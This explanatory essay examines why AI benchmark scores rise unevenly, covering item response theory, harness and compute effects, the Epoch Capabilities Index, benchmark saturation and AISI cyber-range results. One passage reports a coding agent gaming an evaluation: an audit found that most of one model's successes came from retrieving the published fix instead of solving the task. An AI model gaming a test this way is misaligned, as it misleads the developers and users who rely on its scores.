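# Why general gains in AI capability do not raise all benchmark scores evenly

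## What benchmarks measure and what general capability means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use mainly to compare AI models. One benchmark might contain two hundred science questions with four possible answers each, while another might contain several hundred programming tasks from real software projects. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and researchers, policymakers and the public read them as a measure of progress. Evaluation, or eval, is a broader term for any test of a model, including grading by people and trials in real work.

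Benchmark scores rarely rise evenly from one model to the next. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, the score rose from 41% to 75%, a gain of 34 percentage points. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, the average number of correct answers rose from 13.2 to 14.25, a gain of 7 percentage points. These results don't establish that the newer model improved more at puzzles than at mathematics, because a model that already averages 13.2 out of 15 has very little left to gain.

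Such comparisons rely on the idea of general capability, an ability that would make a model better at many different tasks at once. People don't observe this ability directly but infer it from scores. How well they can infer it depends on what goes into a score.

### How a benchmark is built, run and scored

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 language model benchmarks by a team of 29 experts. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it equals the one in the key.

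A benchmark's questions are a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used, and the sampling is often casual. About 43% of the reviewed benchmarks included items that their makers wrote by hand, about the same share reused items from older benchmarks, and 31% included items that a language model had generated. Many combined these sources. One in eight took all its items from data that was easy to obtain, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

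To run a benchmark, an evaluator sends each task to the model and passes the output to a grader. The grader may be code that compares two strings, a suite of software tests, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a trial. Because a model's output varies between attempts, careful evaluators run several trials. Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line. An agent needs software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, which assembles the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls and determines when to retry or stop.

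These choices matter less when the questions are short. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that four public code libraries run the benchmark with four different prompts and differing randomness settings for the model's answers. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on one open model and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. It also found that most of the GPQA scores reported by developers closely matched those from independent runs.

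A published score on an agent benchmark depends on both the model and the harness. SWE-bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from real code repositories. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 45.9% of them in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. That difference is about twice the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard harness. On a smaller set of bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in a general-purpose harness and 68% in one made for software work, so part of that gap comes from using a harness unsuited to the task.

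A benchmark score also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, a model may use per task. Evaluators usually cap this number. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions across many subjects, also rose about 12 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical queries, rose 0.3 points. Counting a run as a success if any one of its submissions was right inflates these totals somewhat, and the FrontierMath sample held only 12 problems. But these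 limitations do not easily explain the contrast between benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests the contrast arises because extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak.

Even the computer an agent runs on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that, with the same model, harness and tasks, success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, differed by 6 points between the tightest and the most generous hardware limits. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under tight limits the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution.

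Grading errors also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%.

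Finally, scores vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-bench Pro. They found that a score from a single run per task could shift by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. Many announced improvements are smaller than that.

### Score, skill and general capability

Suppose a developer announces that a new model scores ten points higher than the old one on a mathematics benchmark. A listener might take this to mean that the new model scores higher on that test, is better at mathematics, or is better at most things. The score alone supports only the first claim, and only if both models were tested the same way and the gap is larger than chance would explain.

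Whether a higher score means more skill depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers study traits, such as personality, that they can reach only through questionnaires. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that users care less about a system's score on any particular mathematics benchmark than about whether it can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance.

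Benchmarks can lack validity for ordinary reasons. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which forbids calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. A fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a structured output format, and a model can lose marks for formatting even when its answer is correct. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

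An invented example shows how much the claims can differ. Model B is the successor to model A, and both take four 100-question tests. The last column gives the true change in skill, which a real table of scores could not include.

| Test | Model A | Model B | True change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 97 | 98 | Large gain, but the questions are easy and two answers in the key are wrong |
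| Competition mathematics | 40 | 70 | Large gain |
| Reading charts | 55 | 55 | None |
| Fixing software bugs | 45 | 65 | None, but B's training data contained 20 fixes that A could not find |

On the bug test, the score rose by 20 points although the skill did not improve. On school arithmetic, the skill improved a great deal but the score rose by only one point, because A had already answered all but one of the 98 questions whose answer key was correct. B is better than A only at mathematics, yet the average over the four tests rose from about 59 to 72, which looks like a broad advance. If the testers had chosen a second mathematics competition instead of chart reading, the average would have risen even more for the same two models.

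A claim about general capability needs many different tests, and some evidence that each score reflects a skill. Single scales such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combine many benchmarks in an attempt to provide that breadth. A model that is better at most things can still be worse at some. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

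### Why scores move unevenly

The scores in the invented table are uneven for three reasons: a test cannot measure the gain, the model improved more in some areas than in others, or a score rose without an improvement in the skill being tested.

School arithmetic is an example of a test that cannot measure the gain. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. A benchmark cannot distinguish weak models from very weak ones when every task is too hard, or strong models from each other when every task is too easy. Item response formulas make this exact by relating a model's chance of success on a task to the model's ability and the task's difficulty. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the highest level anyone has observed on it, so that it no longer separates them. That level can be below 100% if the answer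 key has mistakes.

A test can also be too short or too simple to show a gain. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were in longer, more complex work. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher than older ones when the token budget is large, but that a small budget can hide the difference.

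The scores for competition mathematics and chart reading in the table accurately reflect a real difference in progress, because the model learned more of one than of the other. Training is a likely cause. Morris and colleagues suggest that training aimed at specific goals, such as rewarding answers that a program can check, may make a model's abilities more uneven, but they offer this as something to investigate and did not test it.

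The score on the bug test rose without an improvement in the skill. In the table, the cause is test leakage, the presence of a benchmark's test examples in the training data. Scores can also rise because developers train for a benchmark's format or type of task without using its questions, and an agent with internet access may look up the answer during the test. Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successes of the model Opus 4.8 Max came from retrieving the published fix. With the project history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieval had accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could evidently fix most of those bugs unaided.

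Faulty tasks can raise or lower a benchmark score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working solutions, and others have tests so loose that they accept incomplete ones. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score must come from broken ones.

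In real cases, these causes occur together. Gemini's small gain on the AIME may be a ceiling effect, and its large gain on visual puzzles may reflect better visual reasoning, practice on that type of puzzle, or both. Two pairs of scores are not enough to tell which explanations are correct.

### Jaggedness and the history of the idea

Researchers use "jaggedness" to mean unevenness in a model's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of people. People are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues would count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses matched the typical human ones. The standard example, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats, is that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 while still misreading clocks.

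A model with uneven abilities can still improve evenly across them. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems and found that the systems had broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system. Object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, was among the weakest, though human infants acquire it.

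That contrast is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has refined them for far longer than it has refined abstract thought. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that Moravec's paradox reflects which problems AI researchers found worth working on, and does not predict what will be hard for machines.

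Language models are also uneven within intellectual work. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, a weakness that newer models no longer have. The word "jagged" took hold after 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues published a field experiment with management consultants and described a "jagged technological frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. Unlike Moravec's divide between physical and intellectual skills, which was easy to see, this frontier ran through ordinary office work, and how hard a task looked to a person did not indicate whether AI would help with it.

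## How one gain in ability produces unequal gains in scores

Scores would rise unevenly even if a new model improved by the same amount at everything. The reason lies in how ability turns into a score. Psychologists worked out the mathematics of this for human tests, long before language models existed. Their approach, item response theory, gives a formula for a test taker's chance of success on a question. A common version is:

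P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance of success, θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. It turns −3 into 5%, −1 into 27%, 0 into 50%, 1 into 73%, 2 into 88% and 3 into 95%.

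Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this formula on single questions to build an index of mathematical ability. Researchers also use it on whole benchmarks, where P is the model's expected score.

### The same gain on four tests

Suppose an old model has an ability of 0 and its successor has an ability of 1, and both take four tests that differ only in a and b.

| Test | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Old model | New model | Gain in points |
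|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Matched | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Hard | 1 | 4 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| Steep | 3 | 0.5 | 18% | 82% | 64 |

Although every row compares the same two models, the new one would seem hardly an improvement to someone who saw only the easy and hard tests, and a breakthrough to someone who saw only the steep test.

The gain is the same on the easy, matched and hard tests when measured in odds instead of points. Adding 1 to a model's ability multiplies its odds of success by e^a, which is about 2.7 when a is 1. The odds rose from 20:1 to 55:1 on the easy test and from 1:55 to 1:20 on the hard test. The new model makes about 60% fewer mistakes on the easy test and succeeds more than twice as often on the hard test. These large changes amount to only a few points because the scores are near 100% or 0%.

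For a small gain in ability, the score rises at a rate of a × P × (1 − P), where a is the benchmark's discrimination and P is the model's current score. With a discrimination of 1, that is 25 points per unit of ability when the model scores 50%, and under 5 points per unit when it scores 95%. Higher discrimination makes the score rise faster, but over a narrower range of ability. A model's score goes from 5% to 95% over about 2 units of ability on a benchmark with a discrimination of 3, and over about 6 units on one with a discrimination of 1. Epoch AI notes that steep benchmarks therefore tend to saturate quickly, while shallow ones can separate models over a wider range.

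A benchmark's average score can rise slowly with ability even when the chance of answering each question correctly rises steeply near that question's difficulty. For example, two models with abilities of 0 and 1 might take a test of three questions, each with a discrimination of 3, whose difficulties are −2, 0.5 and 3. Both models almost always get the first question right and the last one wrong. The stronger model scores about 64 points higher on the middle question, but its average score is only about 21 points higher (60.7% compared with 39.3%). Spreading questions over a wide range of difficulty can make a benchmark useful for longer, but each improvement in the models will then move the score less.

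Real gains are also harder to distinguish from luck near the ceiling. Under the usual rule of thumb that a gap should be at least two standard errors, a tester would need about 290 questions to detect the new model's advantage on the easy test, but only about 30 on the matched test. One remedy is to ignore extreme scores. Epoch AI gives a model a separate index for a domain such as mathematics only if the model has scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain.

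*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of benchmarks that are too hard or too easy to separate two models. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

### Guessing and wrong answer keys

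The formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, and on many benchmarks they can't. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions will average 25%. If some of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will lose marks. Researchers can handle both problems by squeezing the curve between a guessing floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Turning the hard test into a four-option quiz sets the guessing rate c at 25%. The old model then scores 26% and the new one 29%. A score of 29% looks much better than 5%, but the gap between the models is slightly smaller, because the old model fails more questions and so gains more from lucky guesses. On the matched test, guessing cuts the gain from 24 points to 18.

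Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach, which compresses the range of scores. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model never matches them by accident, its maximum score is 95%, and the scores on the easy test become 90% and 93%. An observer might think that a score of 93% leaves more room for improvement than it does.

Correcting for the floor and ceiling is simple when testers know both. For WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, Epoch AI subtracts the guessing rate from the raw score, then divides the result by the difference between the ceiling and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. This puts scores back on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can't recover differences hidden by guessing, so two weak models that both score about 25% still can't be ranked.

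### Tasks with many steps

Many agent benchmarks give credit only if the whole task succeeds, so a small improvement in per-step success can produce a large gain in score. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get every step right, and success on one step doesn't depend on the others. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps completes the whole task 0.9^20 of the time, or about 12%. Raising per-step success to 95% raises full success to about 36%. The same improvement would add 5 points to a score that gives partial credit for each step and 24 points to one that counts only finished tasks.

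The length of the task matters as much as the scoring rule. On a task that requires 100 correct steps, a model with 90% per-step success almost never finishes, one with 95% finishes about 0.6% of the time, and one with 99% finishes about 37% of the time. Judged only by their final scores, the models would seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly learn the task.

Real agents don't quite fit this arithmetic, since they can notice a mistake and go back, but we can still use it to estimate how much that ability helps. If an agent that fails on 10% of steps learns to catch and repair half of those failures, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, which roughly triples its success rate on a 20-step task.

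Apparent jumps of this kind caused a long dispute. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) described tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did well, and argued that these gains could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often produced the jump. If a grader accepts a sum only when every digit is right, steady gains in accuracy on single digits barely change the score at first, then raise it sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for answers close to the right one, scores rose much more smoothly with model size.

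That reply explains many of the jumps, though probably not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring rules. In a 2025 paper on why benchmark scores remain hard to forecast, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues traced part of the difficulty to multiple-choice tests, where accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Ho and colleagues cite that paper to support the claim that how well training compute predicts scores depends on the metric.

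A jump in scores that comes from the scoring rule can still matter a great deal to a user. Someone who asks an agent to file a tax return gets little use from 19 correct steps out of 20. An all-or-nothing measure is often closer to what people want to know, although a smooth measure is better for forecasting.

### A network that one model never broke into and two later models always did

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that resembles the steep test. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed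 run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run lost to an infrastructure fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The range has the features of a steep test. The designers planted no weak route, so a model has to find its own way in, and it must chain many steps together before it succeeds. The same change of model had a different effect on scores in shorter tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on sets of individual security challenges.

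| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% |
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored so high on network attack simulation and vulnerability research that a better model had little room to improve. The evasion result is harder to explain, because 51% is in the middle of the range, where a general gain in ability should be visible. GPT-6 Astra may be no better at evasion. Or about half of the challenges may be so easy that both models pass them and the rest so hard that both fail, in which case the score would barely change even if the skill had improved. Results for each challenge could show which explanation is right.

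Because Zero Energy also had a ceiling, the two Astra models can be ranked by the time and money they needed but not by their pass rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test's setup limits how far the result applies elsewhere. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. Thesis9 adds that the network was smaller than most corporate networks, had no cloud systems or real users, and had automated security controls but no security team responding to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, roughly as if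 an attacker already had a foothold. That error lowered b in the formula, and nobody yet knows how the Astra models would do from the intended starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The counts also don't prove that the chance of success went from exactly 0% to 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all 12 of 12 runs about one time in twenty. And we can't tell from one test's scores whether the test is steep or the models improved enormously, because the formula contains only the product of discrimination and ability gained. A gain of 1 unit on a test with a discrimination of 6 gives the same scores as a gain of 6 units on a test with a discrimination of 1.

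Scores on long tests don't always jump from 0% to 100%. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and a planted route. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

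The worked example started from known abilities and calculated the scores. In practice researchers know only the scores and have to work backwards. This is how Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Ho and colleagues describe the method. They treat each benchmark as one large task and use the same formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The original dataset held 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

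Not every model has a score on every benchmark, but these gaps are tolerable because the benchmarks have models in common. For example, if two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 27% on the first while model B scores 73%, then B is 2 units above A. If B scores 27% on the second and model C scores 73%, then C is 2 units above B and 4 units above A, even though A and C never took the same test. A long enough chain of such comparisons puts models from different years on one scale. To keep the comparisons reliable, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

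The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you multiply them all by the same number and divide every slope by it. The original version therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

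The method is least reliable at the extremes of the score range. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, which makes it hard to estimate where the steep part begins. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. They also use each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index. A single number can represent a model's abilities only if scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated.

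### How much of the scale comes from the assumed curve

Benchmark scores can show which of two models did better, but the distance between the models comes from the curve the statistician chose. This is a serious objection to Epoch AI's description of the ECI scale as linear, which means that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained that psychologists take it for granted that traits such as intelligence come in measurable amounts.

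The choice of curve can change how much improvement a score gain implies. With the logistic curve, a rise from 95% to 98% on the easy test from earlier reflects the same gain in ability as a rise from 38% to 62% on the matched test. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, equal gains in ability add equal numbers of points between those limits. If the two tests have the same slope, the rise from 95% to 98% then reflects only about an eighth as much improvement as the rise from 38% to 62%. Ho and colleagues tried such a line on their data. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve explained 86.4%, so there was no real reason to prefer either.

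A more general version of the objection needs no rival curve. Take every ability θ and relabel it as φ = e^θ, and relabel every difficulty b as β = e^b. The formula becomes:

P = φ^a / (φ^a + β^a)

A formula that predicts scores from ability can be rewritten to use the exponential of each ability. The new version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test, so no benchmark result could favor one version over the other. But models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale have abilities of about 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one. The two equal steps become steps of about 1.7 and 4.7, and steady progress becomes exponential. Two measures in actual use are related in a similar way. When Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes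 half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Roughly steady progress on the ECI can therefore appear as exponential growth in time horizon.

This argument implies that we can be sure only of the order of the models. That is enough to explain the uneven scores, because a single gap in ability between the old model and the new one, whatever its size, produces gains of 3, 24, 3 and 64 points on the four tests.

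Defenders of the index can reply that its broad trends would survive a different curve. The logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle. It puts a model that scores 80% about 1.4 units above one that scores 50%, while a straight line with the same slope at the midpoint puts it 1.2 units above. The two differ greatly only near the ends. A model that scores 98% is 3.9 units above the 50% model on the curve and 1.9 on the line. Since harder benchmarks keep replacing easier ones, many models have some scores in the middle, and the long-term trend depends mostly on these. Another curve would change the distances between neighboring models, but it probably wouldn't erase the rise over several years.

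Ho and colleagues also found the trend stable when they dropped random sets of benchmarks. Across 100 trials, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 when they used every benchmark, and 95% of the trials gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that a few unusual benchmarks don't drive the result, but weaker evidence about the choice of curve, because every trial used the logistic curve.

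There is also one reason to prefer the original scale to the relabelled one. On the original scale, every benchmark's curve has the same S-shape, shifted or stretched, while after relabelling, tests with different discriminations have curves of different shapes. If real benchmarks closely followed a single shape, we would have some reason to consider the scale that showed this the natural one, and we could learn more from the scores than how the models rank. But the straight line fits the data about as well as the S-shape, so we can't yet tell which shape is right.

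The reply leaves two problems open. First, benchmark makers design new tests with current models in mind, so the kind of ability that raises a model's score on the index can change over time. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures and noted that those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Fitting other curves to the same benchmarks would not show how much of a speed-up came from better models and how much from a change in what people test.

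The second problem is defining an equal step. In the original units, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, which makes the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 over one and a half times as large as the step before it. Many people had felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data on older models distorted the index. Both explanations assume that there is a correct answer to which step was larger. To find one, people would first have to decide what to count, such as exam questions answered, hours of work saved, or something else they want from a model.

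## Surveys of saturated benchmarks

When scores on a test are near the ceiling, a real gain in ability adds only a point or two. How much this distorts the public picture of progress depends on how many popular benchmarks are near their ceiling. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation.

To choose the benchmarks, the researchers read 61 reports that large developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these reports and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age and size, who wrote the questions, and whether the questions were public.

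### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the best models score too close together to tell apart, but scores on a stagnated benchmark are still well below the ceiling. A stagnated benchmark may therefore separate models again as soon as someone finds a better way to train them, whereas a saturated one has little room left to do so.

To measure this, they use an index that runs from 0 to 1:

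S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. If the five models tie, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

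The index measures only how close the leading models' scores are to each other. It doesn't separately test whether they are near the ceiling, because the researchers use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling, which puts the leading model there by definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. MATH-500, a set of competition problems on which the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, has an S of 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that LiveBench has probably stagnated. The 29 benchmarks are therefore ones on which the leading models have similar scores, and some of them are far from solved.

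### How the count depends on one choice

The standard error depends on the number of questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

Akhtar and colleagues set n to the square root of the number of questions in a benchmark, instead of the usual full number. The benchmarks they survey range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and using the full number would give the largest ones tiny standard errors and very low saturation.

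This choice can change a benchmark's rating from low to high saturation. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Using the square root of 500, about 22, as the sample size gives a standard error of 8.3 points, an R of 0.36 and an S of 0.88, which counts as high saturation. Using all 500 questions gives a standard error of 1.8 points, an R of 1.70 and an S of 0.055, which counts as low.

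The same recalculation works for the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues present as examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Published S | S with the full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
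| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Three of the five benchmarks count as highly saturated in the published version, but only LiveBench still does in the other version, and only barely. Using the full number can only lower S, so the count of 29 could fall but not rise.

Using the full number of questions isn't right either, at least not with the same cutoffs. On MATH-500, the best model missed 4 questions and the fifth missed 9. That gap is not statistically significant by an ordinary test, yet S calculated from all 500 questions would be 0.14, which would class the benchmark as barely saturated. The published version errs in the other direction on long tests. With 500 questions, it can rate saturation as high even when the gap is 2.8 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

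Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on this choice. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighboring category. I would therefore trust the study's ranking of benchmarks by saturation, but another reasonable rule could change the "nearly half" figure a lot.

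### Which benchmarks saturate

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be highly saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those released in the previous two years), but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was a more consistent predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test. Another possibility is that the older tests were written for weaker models, and several generations of better models have since caught up. The data can't separate these explanations.

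Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index, S, is calculated from the number of questions. If the top scores are 93% and 90%, S is 0.94 for a test with 100 questions and 0.56 for one with 10,000. Longer tests can detect smaller differences, but the correlation between size and saturation is not independent evidence of this.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, still separated models after years of use. This may be because experts write harder questions, but models can soon score well on even those. Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, for example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and that Claude Fable 5, released that June,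 scored 88%.

Keeping the questions private made no visible difference to saturation in the study, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much. If secrecy halved the true rate of saturation, from 50% to 25%, a sample of four would still contain two or more saturated benchmarks about a quarter of the time. The result is compatible with secrecy being useless or helping a lot, and it is weak evidence on whether leaked questions inflate scores.

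### A false plateau on SWE-bench Verified

Benchmark scores can level off while models keep improving. This may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from real software projects. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it.

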